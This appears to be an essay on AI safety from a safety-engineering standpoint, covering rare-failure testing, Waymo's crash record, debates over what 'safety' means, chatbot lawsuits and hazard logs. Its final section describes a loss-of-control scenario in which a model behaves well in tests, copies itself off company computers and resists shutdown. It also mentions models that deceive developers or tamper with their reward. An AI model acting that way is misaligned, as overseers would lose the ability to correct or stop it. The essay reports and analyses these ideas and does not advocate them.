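Road deaths are also rare per mile. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the American rate of fatal accidents at a little over 10 per billion miles. A driverless car would therefore need nearly 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 mph would take about 11 years to drive that far. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average about three fatal accidents over that distance and have only a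 5% chance of having none.

The public may also expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the cars might have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing that they are 100 times safer would require a test of 30 billion miles.

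The same rule applies to a chatbot. If a developer tries 10,000 test prompts and gets no harmful answer, the model may still fail 3 times in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that would be 300 failures a day.

Even this bound holds only if the test prompts are like a random sample of real use. If a model has a million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are with someone in a mental health crisis, a test set with no such conversations gives no information about those 1,000. The trials also have to be independent. A set of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, gives much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. Prompts from people trying to make the model misbehave are not a random sample, because those people keep looking until they find a prompt that works.

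### Attempts to manage with less testing

In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, uses the example of a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

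Some engineers had hoped instead to test a program, fix each bug they found, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate to predict the rate after later fixes. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

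Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why debugging improves reliability more slowly over time. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain cause failures less and less often. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures. Since retraining can disturb any part of a neural network, a cautious tester would have to restart the count of failure-free running time after every update.

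Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone with no other information should expect after a perfect test. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. A good record with earlier products doesn't add much evidence. Under similar assumptions, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has a one in twelve chance of failing next time.

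Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets their target. Computers have also become far cheaper since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but said the doubt had shifted to questions such as whether the simulation was realistic and whether the method of judging each result could be trusted. Chatbot tests have the same weakness. If an automatic grader overlooks half of the harmful answers, 10,000 tests with no recorded failures are compatible with 600 failures a day instead of 300.

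Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the evidence available. A protection system with a few lines of code, for example, is easier to assess than a national air traffic control network. Other writers often cite them as having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they deny this. Their original paper did mention British nuclear guidance that caps the reliability claimed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands. Plants that need more protection must get it from something else.

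### Redundant copies that fail together

The usual way to get more protection is to add a backup. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and a voting device takes the majority answer. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails on a given run is about:

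3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one run a second, this comes to about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. The teams would have reached the SIL 4 boundary by testing each version only to a rate of one failure in a million runs, which is feasible. But if the versions always fail on the same inputs, the system fails as often as a single version, about 4 × 10⁻³ times an hour.

Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish independence at these levels either. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence would imply a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in ten million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years and would probably see none. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000. To rule this out, they would have to test the whole system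 for long enough to measure joint failures directly, which the assumption of independence was meant to make unnecessary.

An experiment by Nancy Leveson, who later developed STAMP, and John Knight also contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicted.

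Programmers may make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that even if the teams had nothing in common, their programs would tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same person one time in 10,000. But suppose neither detector ever misses the 98% of pedestrians who are easy to see, and each misses half of the other 2%, such as children stepping out from behind vans. Each still misses one pedestrian in 100 overall, but both miss a quarter of the hard cases, or one pedestrian in 200, which is 50 times the rate for independent failures.

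Redundancy still helps, since the pair in this example misses half as many people as one detector does. But engineers can't multiply the two failure rates without evidence about the hard cases, and the same cases are likely to be hard for networks trained on similar pictures.

### Trust based on understanding

Airliners seem to contradict this. Their critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours, and nobody tests them for anything close to that long before they enter service. Yet the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

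Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers trust such systems mainly because they understand them. The steps from hazard analysis to verification give engineers reasons to believe that few or no dangerous faults remain, and testing supports that belief.

Suppose engineers have good grounds to be 95% sure that a system contains no dangerous faults, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. Even on the worst assumptions about the other 5%, the chance that it will run for another 100,000 hours without failing is at least 96%. An observer who knew only the test result would put the chance at about 9%. Almost all of the difference comes from the engineers' initial confidence, so the 96% figure is reliable only if they had good grounds for that confidence.

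The 100,000 hours might cover the first year of service, when few copies are in use. Experience from that year then supports a claim about the next year, when more copies are in use, and so on. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in driverless car safety, objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first, but say it is tolerable from the start and that later experience lowers the estimate. They and Koopman agree that the method is unsound if it begins with test results alone. Aviation also has a system for investigating every incident and ordering repairs, which catches some faults before they cause a disaster.

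Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the "dependability perspective" and consider it infeasible for the inside of a learned component. Developers hope that a network that does well on its training examples will do equally well on similar cases, but no strong method guarantees this. Nobody therefore has good grounds for the initial 95%, and the engineer, like the observer, has only the test result to go on.

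Bloomfield and Rushby call the opposing view the "trustworthiness perspective". In this view, developers can make the learned component itself reliable enough through careful training, analysis, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both views and expect most real systems to combine them, but they object to treating good results from these methods as proof that failures will stay below a stated rate. Progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, could weaken that objection, but in 2025 they judged that the field was still some way from the understanding they require.

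The National Academies committee says deep learning gives machines richer perception and more effective control. It also says a safety case depends on defining the operating environment, because the system is safe only in environments similar to those its designers considered. This condition is hard for a neural network to meet, since people may not know which differences between environments affect its output. Bloomfield and Rushby describe small stickers that a human driver would hardly notice but that cause image classifiers to misread traffic signs.

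### Guards around a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying as little as possible on the learned component and surrounding it with "guards", separate parts that check what the system is doing and intervene if it breaks a safety rule. For example, a neural network may fly a drone freely within a fixed block of airspace, while a conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position and takes over at the boundary. The light beam that supervises a network on the press is also a guard.

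Designers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing the product, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track so that it doesn't have to recognise cyclists. A driverless taxi in city traffic does have to recognise them, and if its guard relies on the same network as the driving system, neither will detect a cyclist the network misses.

For such cases they suggest layers of protection, like those in a nuclear power station:

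| Layer | Nuclear power station | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Control system | Learned driving system |
| Early correction | Limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range | A second learned system with its own perception, concerned only with safety |
| Last resort | Emergency shutdown | Conventional emergency braking |

Suppose the driving system correctly recognises an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake detects only that something is in the way, and would stop the car violently. The middle layer also treats the box as an unknown obstacle, but it reacts earlier and changes lanes. Engineers can't prove that the middle layer is reliable, but they don't have to, because the strong safety claim depends on the brake. The middle layer's job is to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers and following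 drivers to accept.

The proposal's weak point is that a simple brake that looks ahead can't prevent every kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current automatic brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions, and an American study that sorted crashes into 37 categories. They suggest several specialised backups, such as radar for dense traffic and longer-range cameras for motorways, with a simple detector to choose between them. Someone would still have to show that these backups cover enough of the ways a taxi can hurt people. The layers can also interfere with one another, as happened when Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic brakes in its test cars.

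### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, provides a good test of these arguments, because its cars depend heavily on learned perception and have now driven a long way. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the differences and percentages, which imply roughly these totals:

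| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| An airbag going off | 435 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Luck does not plausibly explain Waymo's lower crash count. Even for the most serious crashes, where the numbers are smallest, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's expected total is about 8, which is still 87% below the figure for human drivers. Any serious doubt has to be about the comparison with human drivers, which Waymo made.

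The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison and reached a similar result. It studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove nearly 50 million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Companies have to report even trivial bumps involving their driverless cars to the federal government, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and kept those that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a difference of 68%, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

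The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the study is limited because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. If we remove all those crashes from the human total but leave the freeway miles in, which is as unfavourable to Waymo as possible, the human crash rate falls to about 3.2 per million miles, and Waymo's is still 60% lower.

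The cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. Even if driving empty had halved the number of injury crashes, which seems too large an effect because pedestrians and people in other cars can still be hurt, correcting for it would leave a 62% reduction.

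Other doubts are harder to quantify. The researchers had to judge which incidents a person would have reported, and they warn that reading descriptions one at a time will not be a workable way to monitor the industry as it grows. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal data and says the cars are safer "on a limited scale". An average over several cities can also hide a worse record in one of them, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

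There is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed and injured people much less often than human drivers would have on the same streets. This is compatible with what Littlewood, Strigini and the others argued about rare failures, because reportable crashes are frequent enough to measure by simple observation, even when nobody fully understands how the system works. Human drivers have one about every 250,000 miles, so they would have had about 200 over the distance the IIHS study covered.

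Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show that they have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents in 271 million miles. By the rule of three, even no fatal accidents over that distance would show only that Waymo's cars were roughly no worse than the average driver. Waymo's most serious category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show whether the cars have fewer fatal accidents.

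Past miles are also weaker evidence of future safety for self-driving cars than for human drivers. A software update can give every car in the fleet the same new fault overnight, whereas human drivers don't all start making the same mistake on the same day. The old version's record is good evidence about the new version only if the two behave alike. Similarly, miles driven in a city without snow are good evidence about a snowy city only if the cars behave alike in both.

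### Whether a lower average is enough

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than by a single viral video. The case for this is strong, because if the cars do injure 80% fewer people, keeping them off the road over one shocking crash would cause many more injuries than it prevents.

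Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, argue that a lower average crash rate is not enough to call a car safe. The average can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, two of them wheelchair users, and a driverless fleet would kill 50, ten of them wheelchair users. Fewer people would die overall, but wheelchair users would be five times as likely to be killed, and they would have good reason to call that unacceptable. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes also has to repair them, even if the model has an excellent overall record.

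The National Academies committee notes that the tolerable level of risk usually changes as a technology develops, and that the Wright brothers accepted more risk than air passengers do now. But the Wright brothers mostly risked their own lives, while a driverless taxi also endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

Rare events can matter more than averages, as a 2023 crash in San Francisco showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless taxi run by Cruise, and the taxi dragged her several yards. Cruise lost its permission to operate in the city, partly because of how it responded to the crash. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a person thrown under the wheels.

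Crash statistics leave out some harms. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. If a taxi blocks a fire engine without hitting anything, its operator's crash rate stays the same, even if someone dies in the fire.

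## Which harms count, and whether chatbot harm is one

Counting injuries, as Waymo and the IIHS did, requires agreement on what an injury is. Guide 51 counts damage to health, property or the environment as harm, a definition that is fairly easy to apply to a press or a taxi. A chatbot that only answers questions has no moving parts, and nearly all the harm it can do happens when a person acts on its answers or is distressed by them.

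### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has undergone concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual broadening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word now also covers abuse between adults at work and abuse online, and Haslam calls this spread to new kinds of behaviour horizontal creep. It also covers unkind acts that are unintentional or happen only once, and he calls this spread to milder behaviour vertical creep.

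According to Fearnley and Habli, the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded horizontally to include human extinction and systemic injustice, such as biased lending or propaganda that weakens trust in elections. It has also expanded vertically to include much milder psychological effects than before, such as anxiety, dependence and compulsive use of social media. Safety engineers already counted severe psychological trauma as harm and studied how crowded cockpit displays overload pilots.

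Fearnley and Habli attribute the spread mainly to the technology. A nuclear power station has clear boundaries and well-understood processes, whereas a chatbot adapts to each user and reaches millions of people, so it can cause kinds of harm that older machines could not. They also cite the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems as evidence of vertical creep, a falling threshold for what counts as harm. But they quote the 2021 proposal, which refers to "physical or psychological harm". The final law requires "significant harm", which makes the ban a weaker example.

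They think a team that uses the wider meaning of safety, and so looks for many kinds of harm, is more likely to notice how one harm leads to another and what it gives up by reducing one of them. They also think safety cases may become clearer, because a developer who can no longer assume that everyone means the same thing by "safe" has to state which harms the argument covers, and for whom.

A vague definition of "AI safety" leads to quarrels between research communities over whose risks count as safety risks, and to a workload that no single discipline can manage. It also makes "safetywashing" easier, which means presenting an improvement in a model's general ability as an improvement in safety.

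Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change is progress or decline. They warn only that a definition that includes everything is useless in practice, and that one limited to the traditional harms misses much of what AI does to people. Habli took a firmer position when writing alone a year earlier. He wanted AI safety to be "both expansive and specific", covering everything from social bias to physical accidents while keeping the specialist methods that engineers use to control physical and psychological harm.

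### Five cases

Guide 51's definition gives a fairly clear answer for most of the harms that people attribute to AI products:

| Case | What suffers | Is it harm under Guide 51? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Life | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a dangerous dose and the user takes it | Health | Yes |
| A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Perhaps health, later | Only if illness or injury follows |
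| A chatbot gives an offensive answer | Feelings | Rarely |
| A hiring program gives women lower scores | Income and fair treatment | No |

The wrong dose is the easiest case. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*), following a schedule that ChatGPT designed (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has tested these claims. If they are true, a safety engineer could analyse the death much like one caused by a misprinted medicine label.

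Reassurance from a chatbot can be as dangerous as an incorrect figure. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

A suicide is also plainly damage to health, but causation is difficult to establish because the person who dies makes the final decision. Habli's definition, however, includes indirect causes. Engineers also must design for what people will foreseeably do, which is why some bridges have barriers. How much a company could foresee depends on the conversation. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker when a user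 has told the chatbot that he wants to die.

Emotional dependence is the borderline case. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may sleep less, see fewer friends or stop going to a therapist, and may become ill as a result. An engineer can therefore record dependence as a hazard without claiming that the attachment is itself an injury. Dependence also increases exposure, because a person who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day will receive far more bad answers than someone who occasionally asks for a recipe.

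An offensive answer usually causes annoyance or hurt feelings, not damage to health. Sustained abuse might damage the health of someone who is already ill, so an engineer would want to know who the users are before ruling that out.

The biased hiring score is the clearest case outside the definition. Losing a job can make people ill, but counting such indirect effects would make almost every business decision a safety matter. Bias in a pedestrian detector is different because it can injure people directly. Engineers can still apply Leveson's STAMP, a safety method, to unfair hiring without calling unfairness a safety problem, because STAMP lets the people affected choose which losses to prevent.

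### Evidence on psychological harm

To support their account of vertical creep, Fearnley and Habli write that one study found mental deterioration in over 34.4% of participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots. The participants in that study, *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), were simulated patients played by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

Each simulated patient had a profile based on material from clinical psychologists and a condition involving depression, delusions or psychosis. It answered a standard psychiatric questionnaire, talked for ten rounds to a character on Character.AI, and answered the questionnaire again with the conversation as an input. The four characters were a possessive demon, the Joker, the sadistic villain Sukuna and the domineering chief executive Alex Volkov. Another AI program kept the conversation moving and steered it towards sensitive subjects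 to test whether the character would break its rules.

Qiu and colleagues counted a rise of even one point in the score as deterioration. They tested two conversational styles, "Meow" and "Roar". For depression under Meow, the score rose in 33 of 96 conversations (34.4%), the lowest of six averages. The highest was 94.8%, for delusions under Roar. A rate that high may reflect a quirk of the simulation.

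The results look less alarming with a stricter threshold. Under Roar, the depression score rose in 43 of 96 conversations, but it rose by at least five points out of 27, the study's minimum for a clinically meaningful change, in only 10. Seven of those 10 conversations were with Alex Volkov. The study also had no comparison group of simulated patients who talked to a kind character or to nobody, so it can't show how much of the change the characters caused.

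Researchers have good reason to use simulations, since it would be unethical to have people with psychosis talk to a chatbot playing a malicious demon. Simulations can also help engineers find hazards. Qiu and colleagues identified recurring problems in the simulated conversations, such as characters that reinforced a patient's low opinion of himself or encouraged isolation. They also built a monitor, EmoGuard, that reviews the conversation every three turns and advises the character. In the two settings they tested, it eliminated the clinically meaningful rises in depression.

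A simulation cannot establish how often real people come to harm. Crash-test dummies are useful because engineers have compared measurements from the dummies with injuries to human bodies. Simulated patients' scores would need a similar comparison with the scores of real patients after similar conversations.

Studies of real users have other limits. Laestadius and colleagues, whom Fearnley and Habli also cite, analysed online posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, and described harm from emotional dependence on it. Such posts can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, published in 2025 by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, those who used it most reported more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

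This evidence justifies including psychological harm in a hazard analysis, but engineers can't yet use it to estimate how often that harm occurs. The mistake about EmoAgent doesn't undermine Fearnley and Habli's main argument, because that argument is about how people use the word "safety", and Qiu and colleagues do describe mental health as a safety matter.

### The lawsuits

*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The most important ruling so far came in a case Megan Garcia brought in Florida in 2024 against Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims and that its app was not a product under liability law.

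In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than ideas expressed in it. Safety engineers would find this distinction familiar, since a court can assess a missing age check much as it would a missing guard on a press, but it is harder to decide when a sentence is defective.

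The parties settled without a finding on whether the chatbot caused the death. In October 2026, Garcia's case and three other family suits against Character.AI ended for good, and the company filed for bankruptcy protection the same month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive attributed the company's financial problems to legal, regulatory and operational difficulties.

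Most of the new cases are against OpenAI. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco on 1 December. One concerns the suicide of a 15-year-old boy, which his father attributes to dark philosophical conversations with ChatGPT.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The courts may therefore have to decide what customers understand by "safe". If customers take it to mean protection from every hazard, as ISO/IEC warned, few companies could keep that promise.

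The states' complaints are also an example of concept creep. Guide 51 covers some of the harms they list, such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice, but not others, such as poor tax advice, the collection of children's data and damage to critical thinking.

### What a safety engineer would ask for

An engineer assessing a chatbot would start with its intended use, meaning who will use it, for what, and in what conditions. Habli noted that general-purpose models often come without an intended use. A notice that the chatbot does not provide medical advice is not a substitute, because people will foreseeably ask about their medicines anyway.

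The next document would be a hazard log, a record of every known hazard that the team keeps up to date throughout the product's life. An invented entry prompted by the epilepsy case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot writes a schedule for stopping a drug that is dangerous to stop quickly |
| Possible causes | The model has learned wrong facts, the user does not mention her diagnosis, or the model goes along with what she wants |
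| Possible harm | Uncontrolled seizures or death |
| Controls | The chatbot writes no schedules for drugs on a list, and sends the user to whoever prescribed them |
| Evidence | 300 varied test conversations for each drug, with no schedule written |
| Person responsible | A named doctor on the staff |

By the rule of three, 300 independent test conversations without a failure would show that the control fails at most about once in 100 such conversations. That rate may be too high for a drug like lamotrigine, and a reviewer could see the weakness in the log.

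AI companies already do some of this work by publishing usage policies and test results for broad categories such as self-harm. These results are useful, but they don't usually connect each hazard to its causes, its controls and a person responsible for it.

The engineer would also want a severity scale. Without one, a benchmark may give an insult the same weight as advice to take a fatal dose, and a developer can raise the score by making the model more polite.

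Finally, the engineer would ask for incident reports. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures exposure. To estimate the risk, the engineer would also need to know how many of these people came to harm and whether the chatbot made that harm more or less likely, but a company rarely learns what happens to a user after a conversation ends.

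Lawsuits partly make up for the lack of incident reports, but they are a poor substitute. They cover only people whose families sue, and settlement terms can remain secret, as they have in the Garcia case. After an air crash, by contrast, investigators publish their findings so that other manufacturers can avoid the same mistake.

### Rules for health software

Some regulators already require most of these things. In England, the health service standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of software used in care, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals or clinics that use it. Each organisation must appoint a qualified clinician as its safety officer, keep a hazard log, write a safety case report and have a process for dealing with safety incidents.

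The 2018 editions of the guidance for these standards have five grades of severity, which include psychological harm. Severe psychological trauma to one patient belongs in the middle grade, and minor psychological upset in the lowest. The team could therefore log an offensive answer from a hospital's chatbot, and would probably give it a low rating and accept the risk. A scale like this removes much of the difficulty with vertical creep, because engineers can include mild harms without treating them like deaths. It doesn't help with horizontal creep, because a biased hiring score, for example, has no natural place on a scale of injuries.

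In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, which requires them to identify hazards and define their own criteria for acceptable risk. Once they learn that their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, they must normally report it within 30 days. An injury is serious, roughly, if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage, so most distress would go unreported.

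Both systems depend on what the software is for. If an English hospital offers patients a chatbot to answer questions about their medicines, someone has to write a hazard log, but these standards usually don't apply when those patients ask the same model through a general-purpose app. In the United States, the FDA can judge what a product is for from advertising and other statements as well as the label, but a company that promotes its product as a general assistant still has a good chance of staying outside the device rules.

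This follows from the principle that safety is a property of a system in a particular context, but it also gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about the context. Wan's parents are in effect challenging this arrangement by alleging that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence. Their argument rests on what the chatbot did for their daughter, regardless of what OpenAI said it was for.

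### A broad or a narrow meaning

Critics of the broad meaning fear that "safety" will stop meaning anything. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, compares this to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also fears that political fights over the diversity of AI-generated pictures will damage work on preventing biological weapons.

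Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about human extinction, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on extinction risk, advised people to name their particular concern, such as deepfakes.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made the case for an "expansive" definition in a 2023 report. Fearnley and Habli summarise its four categories of harm:

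- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or a discriminatory hiring program
- misuse, such as spreading false information
- structural harm, such as the erosion of democratic institutions
- harm in the supply chain, such as poor working conditions for the people who help to build AI systems

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a similar argument in *Science* that year. They wrote that people, if left unchecked, use advanced digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, justice and democracy. They argued that making AI safe must include protecting those values. By that standard, a system that helped a government silence its critics would be unsafe even if it injured nobody.

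Each side also claims its meaning came first. Albergotti says that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" belonged to a small group worried about catastrophe, and that issues such as bias were added later. Nelson told him that the term had always been broad and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, which is older than both. These accounts can all be partly true, because different groups used the same words separately for years. "Creep" is therefore slightly misleading, since the dispute arose partly because existing meanings came into conflict.

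The comparison with workplace safety supports Albergotti's argument, but it also shows that the argument depends on someone else regulating the harms that "safety" leaves out. American workers have a separate agency that deals with discrimination, so leaving discrimination out of "safety" doesn't leave it unregulated. AI has fewer such arrangements, and governments have put much of their money and attention into bodies with "safety" in their names. When Britain turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, it also ruled out a focus on bias. Supporters of the broad meaning could reasonably take this as a warning that governments may neglect a harm once it no longer counts as a safety issue.

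Whether a harm is called a safety problem therefore matters most when no other law covers it well. Someone who loses a job because of a biased score can often sue under discrimination law, whether or not anyone calls the program unsafe. A person who has become dependent on a chatbot but isn't yet ill has much less legal protection.

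## How safety engineers read claims about extinction and loss of control

Human extinction would count as harm under any engineering standard, since Guide 51's definition of harm begins with injury to people. Engineers who are sceptical of warnings about extinction mostly doubt that anyone can analyse it as a risk.

The warnings usually involve loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a typical scenario, a company trains a very capable model and gives it access to computers, money and the company's own research. Training has given the model goals that differ from the intended ones. It behaves well in tests, later copies itself to computers outside the company, and resists attempts to shut it down. Some researchers think that a system more capable than people could go on to kill everyone, for example because people stood in the way of its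 goals.

In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This puts work on extinction in the same field as work on car crashes and biased software. They object both to defining the field by future catastrophes and to treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Their definition does not establish how seriously an engineer should take each danger.

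### Divided opinion among practitioners

Kroll and colleagues "reject questions of risk 'from AI'" that treat AI as a disaster in itself. They think such questions present AI as an alien technology for which engineers must reinvent safety. In 2024 Habli criticised an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats" and, in the same sentence, people who deliberately play down real and pressing dangers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan apply ordinary risk assessment to an existential threat. They analyse a model that deceives its developers alongside one that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

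Others in the profession are more sympathetic. One is Les Chambers, whose complaint about AI companies Ladkin was answering on the System Safety list in 2024. Chambers was reacting to a talk by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and urged the list to "watch and weep". Russell said he did not know how to stop an AI system from misbehaving when nobody understood how it worked.

Ladkin replied that Russell had for decades been among the most cogent commentators on AI and safety, including AI's social and military consequences. His example was Russell's warning about small autonomous weapons, and in praising Russell's judgement he was not endorsing any claim about extinction. He was harsher on his own colleagues, writing that many of them could not distinguish the neural networks that help to control NASA's aircraft from the language models behind ChatGPT. He knew no colleague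 who was even modestly familiar with the methods in Russell's textbook, the leading one in the field.

Kroll and Chambers both complain that AI developers neglect what safety engineers already know. Kroll and colleagues see talk of extinction as part of that neglect, while Chambers took Russell's worry as a description of what the neglect leads to.

### What AI safety researchers publish

A safety engineer might ignore AI safety research if she thought it was all about extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether the research is that narrow. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened nearly 2,800 papers and kept 383, which they sorted by eight types of risk.

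The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, for example when a classifier fails on corrupted pictures. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contains the few papers on extinction and work on AI agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward signals. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete techniques for reducing a risk.

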